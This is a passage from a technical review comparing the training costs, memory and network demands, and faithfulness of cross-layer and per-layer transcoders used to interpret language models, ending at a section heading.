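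However, comparing MOLTs with transcoders at equal L0 favors the MOLTs. Their transforms have ranks of up to 512, and a rank-512 transform has about 512 times as many weights as a transcoder feature, so ten active transforms can be much harder to understand than ten active features. The experiment also used single-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show how a MOLT compares with a CLT. Still, the researchers suspect that something like a MOLT will be necessary to capture a frontier model's MLP layers with a reasonable amount of compute. This view is considerably less hopeful than the one in *Circuit Tracing*, and it applies to PLTs as much as to CLTs.

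By October 2025 Anthropic was also using a different cross-layer dictionary. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. They probably didn't switch to save compute, because a weakly causal crosscoder has as many weights as a CLT with the same number of features and layers. The study does support training some kind of dictionary despite the compute required. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to work out the mechanism without one and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

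The same month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described a way to start training from samples of model activity instead of purely random weights. On a pretrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the method reduced the L0 of weakly causal crosscoders by about 1 per cent and their squared error by about 2.3 per cent. It helped the largest sparse autoencoder, a single-layer dictionary, more, reducing L0 by about 17 per cent and squared error by about 4 per cent.

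Several of Anthropic's 2026 projects use no sparse dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Training two copies of the model by reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but the method's size doesn't grow with the square of depth. The J++ lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is much simpler and uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, go back to individual neurons, which need no dictionary training.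 They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) confirmed that the team had moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into components. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. These reasons concern what safety work needs now and are not evidence that CLTs proved too expensive. But the move weakens the amortisation argument within Anthropic, because a team that traces fewer circuits has fewer uses over which to spread the cost of a new CLT.

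## Which resource runs out first: arithmetic, memory or network bandwidth?

For a CLT on a model with several billion parameters, memory usually runs out first. Before the GPUs can process any tokens, they must hold every weight of the dictionary, along with several other numbers per weight that training requires. Spreading the dictionary over more GPUs solves this problem, but the GPUs then have to exchange data at every step, and a slow network can leave them idle. A FLOP count doesn't account for either problem, so an estimate of GPU hours based on it can be far too low.

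### One training step

Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among accelerators (GPUs or similar chips, such as Google's TPUs). Each accelerator holds the encoder and decoder weights of its own features. At the start of a step, every accelerator receives the same batch of recorded activity, which contains the inputs to the MLP blocks and the outputs that the dictionary should predict. It then computes which of its features are active and what they contribute to the prediction. An all-reduce adds up these contributions across the accelerators and gives each one the total. Each accelerator uses the total to calculate the errors, compute gradients for its own weights and update them. The backward pass needs no second all-reduce, because training doesn't compute gradients for the recorded activity.

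Ameisen and colleagues reserve a fixed share of each accelerator's memory for weights. If that share holds P weights and the batch has B tokens, dense training takes about 6BP FLOPs per accelerator for both PLTs and CLTs. A CLT has more weights than a PLT with the same number of features, so it needs more accelerators (9.75 times as many for a 36-layer model).

Accelerators that share the PLT for one layer add up predictions over the network for that layer only, which is Bn numbers. A CLT's accelerators add up predictions for all L layers, which is BLn numbers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that a CLT uses L times as much network bandwidth per accelerator, and they advise spending more time optimising network operations. Because the CLT also has more accelerators, its total traffic is L(L + 3)/4 times that of a PLT set, or 351 times for 36 layers. This assumes that each layer's PLT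 has its own accelerators. A PLT that fits on one accelerator needs no all-reduce.

In the Qwen3-8B example, with a batch of 8,192 tokens, the CLT has to add up an array of 1.2 billion predicted numbers, which takes 2.4 GB at 16 bits each. The array for a single layer takes 67 MB. Changing the batch size doesn't help much, because arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to it.

The main alternative is data parallelism, in which every device keeps a complete copy of the dictionary and processes different tokens. The devices then add up their gradients, one for each weight. For the Qwen3-8B CLT, that would be 94 billion numbers per update instead of 1.2 billion, and data parallelism would move less data only with batches of more than about 640,000 tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's earlier single-layer dictionaries, recommends using as little data parallelism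 as possible because of the overhead of adding up full gradients. It makes an exception for small dictionaries, where loading the data onto the chips takes longer than the update. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights of their multi-layer dictionaries across many devices. In Draye and colleagues' comparison on CLTs, dividing the features used far less memory per GPU than data parallelism and was faster.

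### Memory for weights and optimiser states

Adam, the usual optimiser, needs three more numbers for each weight: the gradient, a running average of recent gradients (the momentum) and a running average of their squares. A common arrangement stores the weight and gradient in 16 bits each and the two averages, or optimiser states, in 32 bits each (fp32), for a total of 12 bytes per weight. The 94.2 billion weights of the Qwen3-8B CLT then take 1.13 TB before any activations, which requires at least 15 H100s with 80 GB each. The whole PLT set fits on two, and a single layer's PLT takes 3.2 GB, which an ordinary gaming GPU can hold.

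The table gives the memory for several arrangements, calculated from the weight counts. It leaves out activations.

| Storage for each weight | Bytes per weight | CLT (GB) | 80 GB GPUs for the CLT | PLT set (GB) | One PLT (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in 32 bits | 16 | 1,508 | 19 | 155 | 4.3 |
| 16-bit weights and gradients, 32-bit Adam states | 12 | 1,131 | 15 | 116 | 3.2 |
| The same, without momentum | 8 | 754 | 10 | 77 | 2.1 |
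| 16-bit weights and gradients, 8-bit Adam states | 6 | 565 | 8 | 58 | 1.6 |

Most of the public experience with these arrangements comes from an August 2025 joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. They found that 16-bit weights worked well, but training became unstable unless they kept the Adam states in fp32 and used stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with the odds set so that the result is right on average. With ordinary rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, an update smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight's size is normally lost, so a weight that needs many small updates never changes.

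Lindsey and colleagues could sometimes store the states in 8 bits instead of fp32. They also had some success with Adam without momentum, which halves the optimiser's memory, but were still evaluating it. McDougall and colleagues later trained their dictionaries for Gemma 3 with momentum set to zero. This is good evidence that momentum isn't needed, though their CLTs cover only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

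Even the most compact arrangement in the table would narrowly run out of memory on eight GPUs when processing 8,192 tokens at once. The GPUs have 640 GB between them, which leaves about 9.3 GB each for activations. The inputs, targets and predictions for 36 layers take 7.2 GB on every GPU, and each GPU's share of the feature activations takes another 2.4 GB. Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed for activations by processing a batch in smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. Zhuo and colleagues used four micro-batches of 8,192 tokens for each update. The technique doesn't reduce the memory needed for weights or optimiser states, and Lindsey and colleagues caution that very small micro-batches leave the GPU underused.

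Each of these methods saves the same proportion of memory for PLTs as for CLTs, so the ratio of their memory use doesn't change. In practice, the methods matter more for CLTs because they can determine whether a run fits on one machine.

### When training leaves a single machine

A GPU server, or node, typically contains eight GPUs with very fast connections between them. Connections between nodes are slower, sometimes much slower. At 12 bytes per weight, a node of eight H100s can hold at most 53 billion weights, which leaves no room for activations. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features per layer and, by the formula, about 20 billion weights, so it fits easily. The Qwen3-8B CLT fits only with 8-bit states. Lindsey and colleagues warn that larger CLTs quickly become too big for one node, and that inadequate bandwidth between nodes can then slow training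 severely.

The severity of the bandwidth bottleneck depends on the network and the number of nodes. The estimates below are for one dense step of the Qwen3-8B CLT, again with 8,192 tokens and 16-bit predictions. They are based on H100s running at half their peak speed and include only traffic between nodes.

| Seconds per step | 2 nodes (16 GPUs) | 16 nodes (128 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.57 | 0.07 |
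| Adding up predictions, 100 gigabits per second per node | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Adding up predictions, 3,200 gigabits per second per node | 0.006 | 0.011 |

With eight times as many GPUs, the arithmetic takes an eighth of the time, but every node must still exchange predictions for all 36 layers. On the slow network, 16 nodes would spend most of each step on communication. *How to Scale Your Model* calls this "communication bound": communication takes longer than computation, and adding chips no longer gives a proportional speed-up. On the fast network, the all-reduce hardly matters. A well-equipped company may therefore barely notice a problem that makes the same run impractical for a university with older equipment.

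Zhuo and colleagues measured a step for this CLT on 128 GPUs. It took 1.025 seconds with the features divided among the GPUs, as in Anthropic's method. Communication, mostly the all-reduce, took 0.224 seconds, or 22 per cent of the step. The other 0.800 seconds went to arithmetic and memory access, which means moving weights and intermediate results between a GPU's memory and its processors.

Zhuo and colleagues also divided the decoder by output dimension instead of by feature, which left the number of FLOPs unchanged but more than halved the decoder's memory traffic. The step time fell from 0.800 to 0.451 seconds, so arithmetic can't have taken more than 0.451 seconds of the original step, or 56 per cent. Communication, memory access and other overheads took the rest.

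Training on 3.2 billion tokens at 1.025 seconds per 8,192 tokens would take 4.6 days on 128 GPUs, or about 14,000 GPU hours. The arithmetic alone would take only about 1,900 GPU hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. Slower GPUs might explain part of the gap, but an estimate of a CLT's GPU hours based only on FLOPs would probably be several times too low. Zhuo and colleagues say the compute needed for each run kept them from training a larger CLT.

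A decoder that skips inactive features does less arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented one, but they expected the reduction to be large enough that network bandwidth would be more likely to become the bottleneck.

### Why a CLT must train all its layers together

A CLT predicts layer 20's output by adding up contributions from layers 1 through 20, so the right contribution from a layer 3 feature depends on all the others, and training can't calculate the error without them. If researchers trained each layer's features separately, each of the 20 groups would learn to predict the whole output, and their sum could be up to 20 times too large. The weights for all layers therefore have to be in memory during the same run.

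This also makes some standard software poorly suited to CLTs. Fully sharded data parallelism, a common way to train large language models, spreads the weights over many GPUs and gathers them when a computation needs them. It works well when a model uses its layers one after another. Lindsey and colleagues report that dividing a CLT by layer in this way soon causes problems because of the connections across layers. Draye and colleagues found that this approach also ran short of memory at larger scales.

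PLTs have no such connections. Each one has its own target and its own error, so a researcher with a single GPU can train them in sequence, and several teams can train different layers on machines that never exchange data. If one layer turns out badly, only that layer has to be retrained. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in a diffusion transformer (a type of model often used to generate images), uses 32 per-layer transcoders with about 304 million parameters each. That is 9.7 billion in total, about as many as the PLT set for Qwen3-8B. At 16 bytes per weight, training all 32 together would need about 156 GB, twice the memory of an H100. The researchers trained them in groups of at most six, and each group took about ten hours on one H100, so the full set would take about 60 hours on a single GPU. Each transcoder was trained on only 256 million records. Training on 3.2 billion would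 take far longer but need the same amount of memory.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives similar figures for language models. Most of its single-layer transcoders took about three hours on one H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 H200 hours, or 28 hours each.

A group without enough compute to train a CLT on every layer can cover fewer layers. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, describes a CLT for only the fourth and fifth layers of one model. The researchers chose these layers partly because compute was limited and partly because their representations seemed the most interpretable in early tests. A two-layer CLT has only 1.25 times as many weights as two PLTs, so it needs little extra compute, but it can't merge a feature that persists through the rest of the model.

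McDougall and colleagues compromise by first training single-layer dictionaries, which they say train and parallelise more efficiently, and then using selected features as the starting point for a multi-layer one. Joining the full dictionaries would include many duplicates, so they go through the layers in order and, each time they choose a feature, exclude the most similar features in later layers. Joint training starts with a high target for the number of active features and lowers it over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder trained this way, the final decoder weights were still fairly similar to their starting values, so much of the learning had already happened in separate training. Starting from trained features shortens joint training but doesn't reduce its peak memory, because joint training still updates all the layers at once.

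### Storing the model's activity

Training data for dictionaries can take up more space than the dictionaries themselves. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing activations from every layer of Llama 1B takes at least 130 TB per billion tokens. Each token has an input and an output at each of the 16 layers, each made up of 2,048 two-byte numbers, which comes to about 131 kB per token. The same calculation gives 590 TB per billion tokens for Qwen3-8B.

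A full PLT set needs exactly the same data as a CLT, so storage isn't part of the difference between them. Because PLTs can be trained separately, someone with little disk space could store one layer's activations at a time, about 8 TB per billion tokens for Llama 1B, but would have to run the model again for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that recording all layers takes no more FLOPs than recording one, only more bandwidth.

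Some teams have reduced the amount of storage needed. Draye and colleagues compressed the activity for 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to about 4 TB by using 8-bit numbers, which introduced a 12.5 per cent reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B during training and kept only a buffer of 163,840 tokens, which takes about 97 GB at 16 bits. They drew each batch at random from this buffer to mix tokens from many texts. It isn't clear how thorough this mixing has to be. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues later found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the finished dictionary.

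## Do cross-layer dictionaries earn their extra cost?

With equal numbers of features, cross-layer dictionaries usually score better than per-layer ones, but this comparison favors them because they are then several times larger. Comparisons at equal cost are rarer, and their results are closer. Much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) comes from shorter paths in attribution graphs. Some researchers question the value of this advantage, arguing that CLTs shorten paths partly by leaving out steps that the model takes.

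### Crosscoders against sparse autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues compared crosscoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the 2024 note that introduced crosscoders. They trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model, and a separate SAE on each layer. For each compute budget, they tried different numbers of features and training steps and kept the best combination. They scored the dictionaries by training loss.

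The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs when both had the same total number of features, but the SAEs did better at equal compute. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as many FLOPs to reach the same loss. A crosscoder feature in this model takes 18 times as much compute as an SAE feature. If both dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens, the crosscoder therefore matched the SAEs with about a ninth as many features, but it would have had to match them with an eighteenth as many to use the same compute.

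The crosscoder looks much better when sparsity is measured by the number of features active across the whole model. The loss penalizes a feature for every layer it writes to, so it measures how compactly a dictionary describes each layer separately. For someone tracing a computation through the model, the total number of different active features matters more. Lindsey and colleagues compared the crosscoder's L0 with the summed L0 of the 18 SAEs, using the best dictionaries at each of several compute budgets, and found a "dramatic" advantage for the crosscoder.

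Some of this advantage comes from counting a persistent concept once instead of once per layer. A researcher could also group SAE features that are active on the same inputs and get some of the same reduction. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice, because training is partly random and separate SAEs won't divide up concepts the same way. If they are right, the extra compute produces a grouping that would be hard to get otherwise.

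Weakly causal crosscoders, which suit circuit tracing better, were slightly less compute-efficient than SAEs and slightly more efficient than acausal crosscoders. They needed three to four times as many features as an acausal crosscoder to do equally well, but at 18 layers each feature has about 3.4 times fewer weights, so the total number of weights is about the same. All these results come from a preliminary note on a single model, and Lindsey and colleagues judged the interpretability of the features only informally.

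### CLTs against PLTs with equal numbers of features

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs on Anthropic's 18-layer research model. Each had 10 million features in total, so the CLT had about five times as many weights. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | CLT | PLT set |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
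| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness raised to the power of path length | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The paper prints the first three rows next to links to example graphs, and it isn't clear whether the figures are averages or come only from those examples. But Ameisen and colleagues found the same pattern over a larger set of prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the graph scores more than any other change they made to the method.

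The completeness scores are almost equal, so a typical node in the PLT graph has nearly as much of its input explained as one in the CLT graph. The replacement scores differ much more because unexplained input accumulates along a path. The simple-chain rule from the first section comes close to both published replacement scores (see the table's last row). With the same completeness of 0.78 but paths of only 2.3 steps, the PLT graph would score 0.56 under this rule instead of 0.40. Shorter paths would therefore account for more than four fifths of the calculated gap.

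This check is rough, since real graphs branch and the published figures may come from different prompts. Still, it suggests that the shorter paths and the higher replacement score are largely the same finding, so doubts about whether the shorter paths are real also apply to the replacement score.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the model with dictionaries in place of all its MLP blocks and no error terms. CLTs matched the original model's top prediction more often than PLTs with the same total number of features. The largest CLT matched it on 50 per cent of prompts, in a set that excluded tokens the model could easily predict. This is better evidence that the CLT's predictions are more accurate, because the test doesn't involve paths in a graph. CLTs also did better on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, but they again had five times the weights.

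Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries in an experiment on image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, they trained both kinds on a 12-layer version of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with text labels. The model has one token for each image patch and a class token that collects information about the whole image. The table gives the classification accuracy, in per cent, after the researchers replaced the MLP outputs at all 12 layers.

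| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, class token only | CLT, class token only | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

The CLT scored less than half a point higher than the PLTs when it replaced only the class token's MLP outputs, and 0.4 to 2.8 points lower when it replaced the outputs for every token. With the same number of features, a 12-layer CLT has 3.75 times as many weights as the PLTs, so the extra weights brought no meaningful improvement on this measure.

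This may be because patch tokens have little cross-layer structure. In a related CLIP model, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that each layer's own features explained most of that layer's output for patch tokens, whereas the class token depended on many earlier layers. Tokens in language models may behave more like the class token. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure how readable a graph is. Chatzoudis and colleagues kept using CLTs because the decoder shows how much each earlier layer contributes.

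### CLTs against PLTs at equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues report that, at the same training cost, CLTs perform better than PLTs on some metrics and about equally well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the higher cost of each feature. For this to hold on the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features would have to match PLTs with about 50 million, which is plausible because they also found diminishing returns from adding features. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective as PLTs and probably more so, but accept that other groups may find otherwise.

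The joint report of August 2025 describes a test of this kind in more detail. Lindsey and colleagues trained the roughly parameter-matched GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier (2¹⁷ features per layer for the PLTs, 2¹⁵ for the CLTs) on 100 million tokens. The dense training compute of the two types differs by less than 10 per cent. The researchers varied the sparsity of each type and measured the replacement score on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored higher at a given L0, at least up to a few hundred active features per token, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

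The set-up may have helped the CLTs. Both types trained on the same text, but the PLT sets had four times as many features, so they had about 64 training tokens per feature, compared with 254 for the CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues used about 300 tokens per feature in their largest run on the 18-layer model. PLTs with fewer features and more training might have done better for the same compute. In the 2024 crosscoder experiment, which included a search for the best balance between features and training steps, the per-layer dictionaries reached a lower loss.

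GPT-2 is also a shallow model. To make up for its extra cost on a 36-layer model, a CLT would have to match PLTs that have nearly ten times as many features, compared with about four times for GPT-2. This may be possible, because a deeper model may also have more duplicate features to merge, but there seems to be no published cost-matched test at that depth.

Lindsey and colleagues repeated their experiments on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and again found that CLTs outperformed PLTs. Adding a linear connection to the PLTs closed part of the gap. These results show that the ranking wasn't specific to GPT-2, but they are weaker evidence about cost than the GPT-2 results because the researchers don't give the dictionary sizes.

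### Problems with the measures

All these comparisons depend on what counts as one active feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares PLTs, CLTs and its own method on a four-layer language model, using three measures of sparsity: the number of active features per layer, that number adjusted for how many features help to reconstruct each MLP output, and the total number of parameters belonging to active features. Much of the CLT's apparent advantage in sparsity disappears under the third measure. In a 36-layer model, an active CLT feature has an average of 19.5 vectors if active features are spread evenly over the layers, while a PLT feature has two.

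The right count depends on the purpose. L0 is a fair measure of reading effort, because a person reading a graph sees one node with one label for each feature, however many vectors the feature has. But L0 favours CLTs when it is used to measure how simple an explanation is, because a feature with a separate effect on each of 36 layers is more complicated than a feature with one effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a method that splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces and finds which pieces matter for each input. With the usual training objectives, it gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than both PLTs and CLTs under all three counts. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained every method on the same objectives, so differences between kinds of dictionary may partly come from their training objectives.

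Bushnaq and colleagues also found that PLTs and CLTs still used nearly all their features when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces regardless of how many were available. They take this as evidence that larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones instead of finding new ones. If so, matching dictionaries by number of features is a poor way to compare them, even ignoring cost, because that number depends partly on how finely each dictionary divides the same concepts.

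The replacement score has its own weaknesses, since it can fall even when a dictionary reproduces the model's behaviour better. In one GPT-2 experiment, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned PLTs to keep the model's output closer to the original when the PLTs replaced its MLP blocks. The divergence from the original output fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the reconstruction error hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

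More active features can also raise the replacement score. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with JumpReLU that left 32 per cent of the variance unexplained, more than any of their other CLTs. It still had the second-highest replacement score of the four (0.589), which they attribute to its 452 active features per token. The best CLT scored 0.617 with only 360. The choice of activation method changed the score by at most 0.04, far less than the difference of 0.24 between PLTs and CLTs on Anthropic's model. That difference is probably too large to be explained by tuning, but its size doesn't show whether the shorter paths behind it are accurate.

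### Do CLTs skip steps that the model takes?

Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal account a causal crosscoder gives probably differs from the underlying model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues more specifically that a CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a set of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs may then be exactly right even though its graph misrepresents how the model produced them.

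The researchers built a small network by hand so that they knew the right answer. It has four inputs, each either +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h does. The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

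$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum of the four is 2 only when both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network needs both layers, and it can't produce the answer unless the second neuron receives the first layer's output.

The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made with this CLT would show the inputs causing the answer in one step. The second-layer PLT instead learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

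The CLT's training loss encourages this shortcut. Its penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder columns, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers has a combined length only four times that of a feature writing to one, while 16 separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length 16 times as large. TopK limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder columns add no penalty. If an early feature is already active, both methods therefore favor using it to predict a later result over activating another feature in the later layer.

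The original crosscoder loss doesn't give this discount, because it sums the decoder lengths layer by layer. The researchers suggest summing them this way for CLTs too, but hadn't tested it. In an informal test on CLTs for Qwen 3, the change made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers, so it may not be enough to fix the problem.

#### Evidence from language models

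The evidence from large language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, so the training procedure is less likely to have caused the difference.

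Zhuo and colleagues found a milder pattern on Qwen3-8B. When their CLT could distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers, it used 13.8 in layer 3, more than that layer's low reconstruction error would suggest, and only 0.9 in the last layer. They connect both figures to how easily early features can write to later layers. But the CLT also used 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, where reconstruction is hardest, so it hadn't moved everything into the first few layers.

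The critics also measured which layers contributed most to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction. With PLTs, the contributions built up steadily through the model, while with a CLT nearly all of them came from the first two layers. The dictionaries were public releases from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the result. Even a faithful CLT would shift some influence towards early layers, because it represents a persistent feature at the layer where the feature first appears. The result is therefore consistent with the objection but doesn't show that the CLT skipped anything.

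The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B can complete the phrase from memory. The per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for "sell" includes features for words related to selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and to none of 20 control prompts, so they are not specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

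The researchers found no matching verb features in the CLT graph, which mostly connects the answer directly to features in the first two layers. A reader would conclude from it that the model looks up a memorised phrase. The PLT graph suggests that the model combines memory with general knowledge of grammar. The interventions make the PLT account more credible, though this CLT may have failed to learn one useful feature. PLT graphs can also show structure that the model doesn't have, and the researchers concede that they can't be certain which graph is right.

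#### Replies to the objection

Other researchers have questioned how much the toy model proves. A network could compute the same function in one layer, and a lookup table might then be a perfectly good description. That objection doesn't justify the CLT's description here, because the network under study uses two steps and the graph is meant to show how that network works. A stronger objection is that faithfulness matters mainly because it helps predict what a model will do in new situations. The CLT made no mistakes on the 16 inputs, and the researchers who studied the toy model didn't report whether it would fail on others, such as values between −1 and +1.

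Anthropic's perturbation tests don't show that CLTs are generally less faithful than PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity at one point in both the original model and the version built from dictionary features, then compared the effects in later layers. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the cosine similarity between the effects was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 one layer after the change (1 means the effects point in the same direction) and fell over later layers. PLTs gave broadly similar figures, though their errors were smaller one layer after the change but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

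However, experiments that turn a feature up or down can easily miss a step that the CLT has skipped. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct connection between two features is almost certain to pass such a test. The experimenter adds the first feature's output directly, and the second feature reads it through fixed weights. Suppose the model uses A to compute B and B to compute C, but the CLT has a direct connection from A to C. Suppressing A will still change C as the graph predicts. The critics recommend blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute in parallel and fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result.

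#### What this means for shorter paths

A shorter path is an improvement if the CLT has merged repeated copies of the same feature, and there is good reason to think this happens often. In many models, including Anthropic's 18-layer one, the residual stream grows from layer to layer and normalisation scales it down before each block. Information therefore fades unless later layers keep amplifying it, which would produce chains of near-copies like the Copenhagen features in the PLT graph. The 2024 crosscoder also had a low loss for its number of features, which suggests real duplication because its penalty gave no discount for writing to many layers.

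But path length and replacement score improve just as much when a CLT skips a real step. No published figure separates the two causes of the drop from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so the whole reduction can't be assumed to be a benefit. A missing intermediate step may do little harm when a researcher wants to know which words in a prompt influenced an answer, but it could reverse the conclusion about whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it.

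In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used PLTs to study a question of the second kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The choice is notable because Ameisen was the first author of *Circuit Tracing*. They describe CLTs as generally sparser at a given error but say they take more resources to train and use. When the largest model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" activate features that promote "a" or "an", and the model writes "an". Amplifying the accountant features had a much weaker effect when they held all other features fixed, so the effect depends largely on the intermediate features. A graph that connected "accountant" directly to "an" would have hidden part of the mechanism they were looking for.

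Anyone with the compute to train a CLT can also train PLTs to check it against. For a 36-layer model, a PLT set with the same number of features adds only about 9 per cent to the dense training compute. If the PLT graph contains an intermediate feature that the CLT graph lacks, an intervention on the original model can help to show whether that feature affects the model's output.

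## How much does computing only with active features save?

Almost all of the dense arithmetic in the Qwen3-8B CLT's decoder is multiplication by zero, because only 360 of the CLT's 1.18 million features are active on a token. Sparse decoding looks up only the active features' columns, scales them and adds them up, which gives the same prediction with about 3,300 times less arithmetic in the decoder. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the method to this CLT, however, each training step became only 2.9 times faster, because much of the original step was spent moving data and the encoder still has to process every feature.

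### Why CLTs benefit most

Sparse decoding relies on kernels (small GPU programs) that skip the zeros. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, describes such kernels for single-layer dictionaries. They handle the decoder's forward pass, both of its gradients and the encoder's gradient, because inactive features contribute nothing to any of these. The encoder's forward pass stays dense because it has to compute every feature's response to determine which features are active. The paper gives 6-fold as the largest possible saving. For a PLT the limit is 5-fold, because training on recorded activity needs no gradient for the input.

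A CLT has the same encoder as a PLT set but a much larger decoder, so it gains far more. When very few features are active, the FLOPs per token for both approach the cost of the encoder's forward pass:

$$C_{\text{PLT}} \approx C_{\text{CLT}} \approx 2Lmn$$

With dense arithmetic, they were 10Lmn and (3L + 7)Lmn. The table applies this to Qwen3-8B, assuming 360 active features per token across all layers and no auxiliary loss.

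| Dictionary with 1.18 million features | Dense FLOPs per token (billions) | Sparse FLOPs per token (billions) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT set | 48 | 9.7 | 5-fold |
| CLT | 556 | 9.8 | 57-fold |
| Acausal crosscoder | 1,739 | 348 | 5-fold |

When only active features are computed with, the cross-layer transcoder goes from needing 11.5 times as much arithmetic as the set of per-layer transcoders to needing less than 2 per cent more. An acausal crosscoder does not get a comparable saving, because its features read from every layer and its encoder is as large as its decoder.

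Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse kernels and communication, neither of which they had implemented, could reduce a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to L/2, or 18 for a 36-layer model. This estimate looks conservative. L/2 is roughly the ratio of decoder weights to encoder weights, so it seems to omit any saving from the encoder's backward pass, which they note can also skip inactive features.

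Sparse decoding also affects what counts as a fair comparison. If researchers match a PLT set and a CLT on sparse arithmetic, the two have nearly equal numbers of features, and the CLT usually performs better. If they match them on memory instead, the PLT set can still have nearly ten times as many features at this depth.

### Features just below the threshold

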